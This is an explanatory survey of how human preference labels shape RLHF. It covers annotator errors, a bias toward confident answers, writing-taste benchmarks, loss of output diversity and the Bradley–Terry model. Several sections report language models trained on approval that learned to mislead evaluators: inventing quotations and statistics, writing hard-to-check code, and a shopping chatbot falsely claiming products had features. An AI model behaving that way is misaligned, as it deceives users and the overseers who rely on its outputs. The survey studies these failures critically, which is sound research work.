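In a simple model, annotators who notice an error always choose the accurate response, and those who miss it choose the inaccurate one 60% of the time. The accurate response then wins 58% of the time if 30% of annotators notice the error, but only 46% of the time if 10% do. In the second case, a reward model fitted to many such pairs would learn to favour the inaccurate response on average. Collecting more labels would not help, because it would only estimate the 46% more precisely.

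### Summaries that are easy to check

Summarisation models trained by Ziegler and colleagues showed an early sign of this problem. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, although nothing in their design favoured copying. The copying was selective, since the Reddit model's summaries started with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

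Copying helped keep the summaries accurate, because a sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones were accurate. For a model trained by imitation, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Annotators had been told to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, so learning to copy was consistent with their instructions.

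Annotators preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and accuracy doesn't explain why. They also slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators were mainly checking for copied text, which takes seconds and doesn't require understanding both the source and the summary, as judging a paraphrase does. When Stiennon and colleagues later supervised their annotators more closely, a better model beat Reddit users' own summaries only 61% of the time, which suggests that this shortcut accounted for much of the 96% result.

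The researchers collected labels continuously while the model trained, so by the time they identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels had already influenced the reward model. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the annotators only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

### Which errors lower a score

Most chatbot answers have no source text to compare them with, so checking them takes more work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines which faults affect people's overall judgement, using 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references.

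One group of crowdworkers marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring format or length requirements
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request (inconsistency)
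- self-contradiction

A different group scored each response from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used separate groups because a checklist can change what people care about. When the first group also gave overall scores, their scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than the second group's did.

Hosking and colleagues then predicted the second group's scores from the first group's error marks:

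score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Each e is the extent to which the first group marked that error as present, and its weight w is the expected drop in score. The weights come from a Lasso regression, which sets small weights to exactly zero. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest in the sample, so the regression is weak evidence of how much people mind them.

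Factual errors are often harder to notice than refusals, which are obvious at a glance. One of the models in the study, asked how to make sloe gin, listed "sloes (prune plums)" among the ingredients. Sloes are the fruit of the blackthorn, a different plant, but a reader who doesn't know this will see a clear recipe. Among the annotators who looked for errors, agreement corrected for chance was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

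The small weight for factual errors has several possible explanations. People who gave overall scores may not have checked the facts, or they may have noticed errors and not minded much. The regression could also understate the weight, because it relies on errors that other crowdworkers noticed. If those workers missed many, they labeled inaccurate responses as accurate, which shrinks the difference in score between responses labeled accurate and those labeled inaccurate.

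Annotators probably missed errors largely because they did not check facts, given how fast they worked. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for scoring a pair of responses, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than about 83 seconds on a prompt and two responses. The prompt could be a whole news article. The group looking for errors earned 60 pence a pair and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at the same hourly rate they spent under three minutes on each pair.

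Asking annotators directly about each type of error doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these responses lower more than 97% of the time, as they should have. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers think people form a first impression of a response and then find the errors they expect.

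### Confident mistakes

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects this impression by adding hidden instructions to the models' prompts. Some asked for a cautious and uncertain response, some for an authoritative and persuasive one, and others for simple or complex language. They collected 1,500 responses. Separate groups again marked errors and gave overall scores, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each response was.

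The instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
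| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors in assertive text than in cautious text, while the researchers found about twice as many in assertive text as in cautious text. Crowdworkers reported errors at roughly a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary responses and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. They also reported fewer inconsistencies with the request in assertive text (2.6%, against 5.0% with no instruction), although the researchers found more in assertive text.

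Hosking and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own labels, and concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. They had written the hidden instructions and knew what they expected to find, and an authoritative tone is easy to recognise. The samples are also small, with 300 responses divided among five conditions, or about 60 each. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three responses, which is weak evidence that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. There is stronger evidence for the large gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers and for its direction, though its exact size depends on how strict the researchers were.

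Assertive responses also got better overall scores. Perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. People may reward confidence, or models may sound more confident when they can give a good answer. Timid responses were also more often unhelpful. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusing was the most heavily penalised error in the first experiment. Still, assertiveness doesn't seem to depend on quality alone, because models differed in how assertive they sounded at the same quality score. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others, but it differed from them in too many ways to isolate the cause.

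### Three minutes with a story

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of responses through instructions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval itself makes errors harder to notice. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

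The annotators were more capable than typical crowdworkers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They hired ten students experienced in Python for the programming task. All had passed a training phase, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes to judge an argument, with access to the passage, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

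For the reading task, the researchers trained the model twice, once with a reward model based on Arena votes and once with another based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and nearly as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

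| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

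The models' true accuracy hardly improved, so the increase in approvals came mostly from evaluators approving more mistakes. On the reading task, the evaluators started only slightly better than chance and, in one of the two versions, ended up worse than chance. Reduced effort doesn't explain the change, because they used the full three minutes with both the original and the trained reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's code than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

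The trained reading model got better at inventing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In programming, the trained model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, which was harder to follow. Evaluators resorted to running three to five tests, and some wrong programs passed them all, including one that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests.

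Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the explanations were no more convincing than before, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. A developer relying on human approval would have had little reason to prefer the more accurate model.

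### How much of this came from the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and concluded that flaws in the training probably caused much of the effect. The code cut each story off at about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. Under these conditions, a model can gain reward by being persuasive but has little chance to gain any by being correct.

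Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model. The original setup gave a similar result, and their model answered "A" or "B" almost every time regardless of the question. They then switched to a newer model that could read the whole story, had it reason before answering, and gave the story to the reward model as well. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

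Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the story as deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. That is true of many annotators, but their paper didn't mention the omission and presented the training as standard practice. The replication is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues could afford only a few training runs and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the programming model.

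These criticisms concern how the model learned to write misleading answers, more than how people responded to them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passage and still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that careful readers with three minutes miss errors in a persuasive text. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on preference labels produces such texts, because a model that can find the right answer can more easily get approval by giving it. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the general risk real, and say that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

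### Whether experts notice more

Hiring annotators for their expertise helps only if they really have it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in English language got 68.5% right, against 69.0% for those who made no such claim. A group of local students with training in the subject, none of them native speakers, got 80.8%. The study suggests that the recruitment site's description of expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. A screening test like the one used for InstructGPT is a better safeguard than relying on applicants to report their own expertise.

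Experts can also differ from crowdworkers in judging tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how the two groups judged replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of conversations with a reply that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% partly reflects how many crowdworkers judged each conversation, since a larger group is more likely to include one dissenter. Still, an annotator who mistakes a dismissive reply for a sympathetic one may well choose it over a kinder reply.

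Crowdworkers also report errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-examined 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors in generated text and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the workers had passed a qualifying task. In a preference dataset, such a mistake would count against an accurate response.

Combining several people's verdicts removes only some of these mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 crowdworkers to check individual sentences from Gemini's answers, using the web. Single verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among five or six people were right 80.6% of the time. If people had made their mistakes independently, a vote among five would have been right about 90% of the time. Many of them must have missed the same errors, as one would expect if some false statements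 are harder to check than others.

The participants checked one sentence every two minutes and 23 seconds. At that rate, checking two responses with ten factual sentences each would take about 48 minutes. Few annotators have that long to label a pair, and a developer that paid for that time would get far fewer labels for its money.

### Help from sources and models

Jain and colleagues built an AI assistant that searched the web for evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On its own, it was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the assistant's verdict when it was confident and the people's verdict otherwise raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

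They then tested ten ways of helping people with the 280 difficult sentences. When people saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. When they saw only the search results and relevant quotations, they did better where the assistant was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. As people became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

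Other recent studies also find that people benefit from assistance mainly when it is correct:

- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. One form of help raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right, but brought no significant gain where it was wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted incorrect ones more often than not.
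- In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court rulings against absent defendants met legal requirements. They generally did better with an assistant than either did alone. They caught most of its mistakes, and their gains from its correct advice outweighed the smaller losses from following bad advice.

The people in these studies judged whether something was correct rather than choosing between two responses. An annotator comparing chatbot answers also has to weigh any error she finds against the answers' other qualities. The results therefore show how help affects what people notice, but not how much it would change preference labels. They do suggest that showing annotators a model's verdict is risky if the aim is an independent check on a similar model, since both models may make the same mistakes. Showing sources and quotations seems safer,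 at least for people new to the task.

### Errors that only the outcome reveals

With enough time, an annotator could catch some errors, for example by looking up what a sloe is or by reading a whole story before judging an argument about it. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who had no time limit. Other errors appear only after the user has acted on the model's advice.

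Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such errors with simulated shoppers in *RLHS*. A chatbot had a list of three products and their features, which the customer could not see. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation claimed that two of them did. The customer would be satisfied when rating the conversation and would be disappointed only once the television arrived.

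A customer's rating at the end of the conversation depends on how well they expect things to turn out:

expected value = E_b[U]

Here U is the value of the eventual outcome, and E_b is the average over outcomes according to the customer's beliefs b. A chatbot can raise this average by giving advice that leads to better outcomes, or by making the customer's beliefs too optimistic. To fix this, Liang and colleagues simulate what happens after the purchase and collect the rating then. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is imperfect.

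One study trained a shopping chatbot on customers' ratings and scored the outcome for each customer. The score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but their average score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When it trained on ratings collected after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and the score both rose.

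A language model played the customer and gave the ratings used for training, so the experiment can't measure how often real people would be misled. Liang and colleagues report that participants in an online study also got better results from the chatbot trained on delayed ratings, and were more satisfied with it. The television example also depends partly on what the customer could check, since a real shopper could look up the resolution before buying.

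Annotators can't check some advice against any source. A student who asks for a revision timetable can judge at once whether it is clear and looks manageable, but she won't know until the exam whether it left enough time for the hardest topics. An annotator would have to guess, even after studying the timetable for an hour. To label it by its results, a developer would have to go back to the student weeks later, and even then her grade would depend on much besides the timetable.

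## Taste and originality in writing

No test shows whether a poem is good in the way that an exam shows, at least roughly, whether a student's study timetable worked. A developer who wants a model to write good poems must therefore rely mostly on readers' preferences. Readers respond partly to competence, which covers grammar, relevance and clarity. They also respond to style, originality and emotional effect, all of which a competent text can lack.

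*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for a modern poem about the old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen, which no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard. Most chatbots can write a poem that mentions the faded stickers on its door and describes it as a guardian of family memories, since both are in the request. On the paper's 0–3 annotation scale, such a poem might well get a 2, which is for writing that is complete and well structured but predictable. A 3 is for original work good enough to publish. Experiments so far suggest that preference labels can teach a model to reach 2, but it is much less clear whether they can teach it to reach 3.

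### Pairs without obvious errors

Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench to test whether reward models recognise that step. Two creative-writing instructors planned requests for 51 kinds of writing, from poetry to product reviews, and 20 language models wrote five responses to each request. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest. The finished benchmark has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

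The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators scored the same response higher, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not very different. The first two conditions removed the most contested cases, where annotators saw no difference or their scores cancelled out. In the English pairs, winners scored 2.9 on average and losers 1.6, so the benchmark mostly tests fairly clear differences. The length condition was loose, and English winners averaged 1,450 words compared with 840 for losers, though a few very long texts account for much of that gap (the medians were 962 and 792).

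Four standard reward models, which output a single score, picked the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models reach about 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors, so the models have little basis for choosing between texts without errors.

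The average of the four models includes a reward model for mathematics, which few people would choose to judge poems. Its English results also match another model's exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best of the four was right on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, which is too many to be luck. Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varies, with scores on Chinese poetry ranging from 18% to 82%. But nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it may have only 11 pairs, in which case those two models got two and nine of them right.

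Reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge did better on average, largely because of one model:

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasons first) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasons first) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasons first) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Ying and colleagues present the 81.8% as evidence that judging taste requires explicit reasoning. However, two models of the same size that both reason before judging scored 25 points apart in English. The researchers also asked 14 general-purpose language models to judge the pairs. The models averaged 53.9%, and those that reason at length did no better than the others. Something else about the best model, perhaps its training data, must account for much of its lead.

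Newer judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 263 of the pairs, one of them with its thinking mode both on and off. Average accuracy was about 58%, with or without a rubric (a written list of criteria). GPT-5.2 scored 53% without the rubric and 57% with it. Swapping the order of the two texts changed the verdict on 79% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 46% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Kimi-K2.6.

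A reward model may score low on this benchmark because it learned a different literary taste from the annotators', or because it failed to learn any. The standard reward models were trained on other people's labels, and the English verdicts came from four annotators with eight hours of training on one scale. A fairer test of whether labels can teach literary taste is to train a reward model on judgements of stories and check whether it predicts further judgements from the same kind of reader.

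### What Reddit votes measure

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, tested how well models could pick which of two stories got more reader votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 later pairs. The best trained models chose the story with more votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest judge without this training, did so 73% of the time, and small open models scored between 56% and 66%.

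Vote counts needed extensive cleaning before they were useful as labels. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the winner was posted later than the loser. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear margin. Longer stories still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until shorter and longer stories won about equally often. To check whether this helped, they trained the same small model on less carefully filtered data. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs filtered for posting time but not length, it reached 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story.

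The researchers read 50 of the pairs to see what readers had liked. Winners often had a twist or a good joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losers tended to be dry or confusing, and one science-fiction story had too many characters. Grammatical errors rarely seemed to decide the result. The votes therefore reflect more than competence, and a reward model can learn some of what they reflect.

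But a vote count mainly measures how many readers a story pleased. A strange story that a few people will remember for years can lose to one that many people find mildly amusing. Fein and colleagues also note that people vote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. To test whether the reward model's learned taste applied beyond Reddit, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the model's highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each of 40 prompts. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. That is a modest result for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

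LitBench tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly, because Fein and colleagues trained similar models on the same pairs with and without it. Accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when the model had to write an explanation, modelled on GPT-4.1's, before choosing. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that relevant labels matter more than whether a judge reasons, and that reward models trained for other purposes predict preferences in fiction poorly.

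### Trained writers and lay readers

Most Reddit voters and crowdworkers are not professional writers, and writers judge prose differently. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers with MFAs in creative writing imitated particular authors, and language models wrote competing passages from instructions and examples. Expert judges preferred the human passage for its writing quality in about 83% of 150 comparisons, while lay judges did so in 44%. A developer who collected labels only from the lay judges would have seen no sign of a problem with the model's prose.

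The experts objected to a particular style of AI writing. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's work, experts preferred the human passage only about 38% of the time, and lay judges 31%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* suggests that this training removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language that experts had used to recognise the model's writing.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports much the same reversal with a very similar design. Its statistical model estimates that readers with an MFA would choose the fine-tuned model's passage over an expert's 58% of the time for quality and 74% for fidelity to the author's style. For college-educated general readers, the estimates are 70% and 80%.

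These models learned by imitating whole books, without anyone comparing passages. A novelist's books contain thousands of decisions about rhythm and word choice, while a label on two passages records only which one was preferred. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore be a better way to teach a style than preference labels, at least when the developer has enough suitable text. The result is weaker evidence about originality, because a passage can imitate an author very well without containing anything new. The passages were also at most 450 words long, too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot.

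Hiring writers as annotators would make the labels stricter, and possibly more consistent. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. Annotators of ordinary preference datasets, by contrast, disagree about aesthetic taste, among other things.

### A slight preference for certain words

Some of the habits that experts dislike may come from annotators' own preferences. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines the vocabulary of scientific abstracts, where words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became more common after chatbots appeared. Juzek and Ward gave two versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had each write a continuation. One was the pretrained model, and the other, Instruct, had also been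 through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

The pretrained model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the Instruct model used it 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more often than the pretrained model did. It also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

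The two versions differ in more than their preference training, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people choose text that contains these words. They had the Instruct model write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, then paired abstracts that contained many of the words with abstracts of similar length that contained few. They left out abstracts with the most notorious words, including "delve". They drew participants from Global South countries where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit annotators there. In 4,039 judgements of 30 pairs, participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

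Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats every judgement as independent, even though each participant gave as many as 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Its very small p-value comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The preference is only about one and a half standard errors above an even split, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

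A preference this slight could still matter, because training can amplify small biases in the labels. If the preference is real, its cause is unclear. Participants might have skimmed unfamiliar text and taken certain words as a sign of quality, or the words might be more common in the English they use. But in the pairs where one version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, though they noticed this pattern only after collecting the data.

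### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general preference that could make a model's writing repetitive. They argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. To express this mathematically, they use the starting model's probability for a response as a measure of how typical it is:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π₀(y|x)

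Here q is the true quality of response y to prompt x, r is the reward inferred from the labels, and π₀ is the model before preference training. The number α measures the strength of the bias. If α is zero, the reward reflects quality alone.

As explained earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Replacing r with the formula above gives

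π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so differences in the starting probabilities grow, and they grow more when β is small.

Suppose a model can write only two poems about the grandmother's refrigerator, and they are equally good. In the conventional one, the refrigerator guards the family's memories. The other describes the family through the old shopping list on the refrigerator door. The model initially writes the conventional poem 80% of the time.

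| α/β | Exponent | Conventional poem | Unusual poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

With α/β at 1, for example, the odds in favor of the conventional poem rise from 4:1 to 16:1 (0.8² = 0.64 against 0.2² = 0.04). The unusual poem would have to be better by (α + β) · ln 4 to become equally probable. If α and β are both 0.1, that is 0.28 points of true quality, twice what it would need without the bias. Collecting more labels would not correct the bias, just as it would not correct errors that annotators miss.

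The main evidence that α is positive comes from preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises this evidence as a tendency to prefer responses to which pretrained models assign higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues connect this tendency with psychological research on people's preference for the familiar.

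Equally correct responses can differ in fluency or clarity, and the clearer one may be more probable partly because people usually write clearly, in which case α would include some real quality. Length also complicates the estimate. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so the formula taken literally predicts a preference for short answers, while annotators tend to prefer long ones. The bias is plausible, and the formula shows how it would narrow a model's output, but this doesn't establish how much of the repetition in today's models the bias causes.

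### The lighthouse keeper named Elias

Repetition across a model's outputs is also hard for annotators to notice. A reader comparing two stories may like a heroine called Elara, but cannot tell that the model gives the heroines of thousands of other stories the same name. A label can record that one story is fresher than the other, but not that both resemble the model's other stories.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured how often 20 models reused character names in four languages. Across a model's ordinary stories, two randomly chosen characters had, on average, a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name. When the most common names were forbidden, the models settled on other names and repeated those.

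Given little direction, current models often write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of this character. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of the open model OLMo 3, only about 3,053 contain any of the 11 unusual words that mark this kind of story, but the model writes such stories far more often than that share would suggest. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training leads models to prefer the safest stories they have seen. Their count combines supervised examples with the winning responses from preference pairs, so it doesn't show which had the greater effect.

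In pre-registered tests, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared models after each stage of training. It measured variety by how hard it was for a model to predict each new response to a prompt from the previous ones. Variety fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after direct preference optimisation, and again after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Of these stages, only direct preference optimisation uses preference labels.

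Models can lose most of their variety at different stages of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related lines of models, Think and Instruct. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, which left little for preference training to remove, while Instruct lost most of its variety in preference training. Both ended with similarly low variety. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, preference training slightly increased variety. A developer who compared only the pretrained and finished Think models might blame the preference labels for a loss that mostly happened before preference training.

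Models can still produce more variety than they usually do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues got more varied responses by asking for several at once, each with a stated probability. The probabilities may be unnecessary, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers together without them worked about as well, and sometimes better. A user who asks for only one story will still not see the alternatives.

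Supervised fine-tuning does not have to make a model's answers less varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers from the same model match, and compared this with the rate among the people the model is supposed to imitate. On survey questions, three of the four models started with typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After fine-tuning on enough real survey answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human rate too.

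The difference between the two rates also provably can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that learns its examples accurately enough must therefore reproduce their variety. These examples were surveys and programs, and nobody has shown that the same amount of data would reproduce the variety of fiction. The result also depends on which examples the developer chooses. If another chatbot wrote the demonstrations and set half of its stories in a lighthouse, an accurate copy will do the same.

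## Fitting one score to many choices

When readers disagree about which of two poems is better, supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to write both kinds, but a reward model has to give each poem a single score. Most developers convert readers' choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each response a positive strength s and assumes that people choose between two responses in proportion to their strengths:

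Pr(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, people choose it 75% of the time. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers have it output the logarithm of the strength, r = ln s. Substituting s = e^r and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

with σ as before. The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

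The model rests on the strong assumption that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, but their actual preferences may not follow this pattern.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For each label, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss on a comparison is about 0.13 if the chosen response is two points ahead, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response is two points behind. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change those scores most.

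Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 prefer A. Let d be the score gap r_A − r_B. The total loss is then −73 ln σ(d) − 27 ln σ(−d). In gradient descent, each label for A raises d in proportion to 1 − σ(d), and each label for B lowers it in proportion to σ(d). The loss is lowest when these effects cancel, which happens when 73(1 − σ(d)) = 27σ(d). This gives σ(d) = 0.73, so d = ln(73/27), or about 0.99.

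Most pairs have only a few labels, and many have just one. On a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training on that pair alone would push the scores apart without limit. This usually doesn't happen because the network uses the same parameters for every pair, and some similar pairs in the data have the opposite winner. A gap of 0.99 from a real reward model therefore estimates how people would divide over pairs like this one.

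### What the score leaves out

Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so the labels can't determine an absolute level. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

The score also can't show why people chose a response, because the labels don't record their reasons. The gap is 0.99 whether the 73 people who chose A valued its accuracy or liked its headings.

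The gap between the scores for A and B depends on how many people prefer A, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. Someone who barely prefers A counts as much as someone for whom B would be a disaster. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant.

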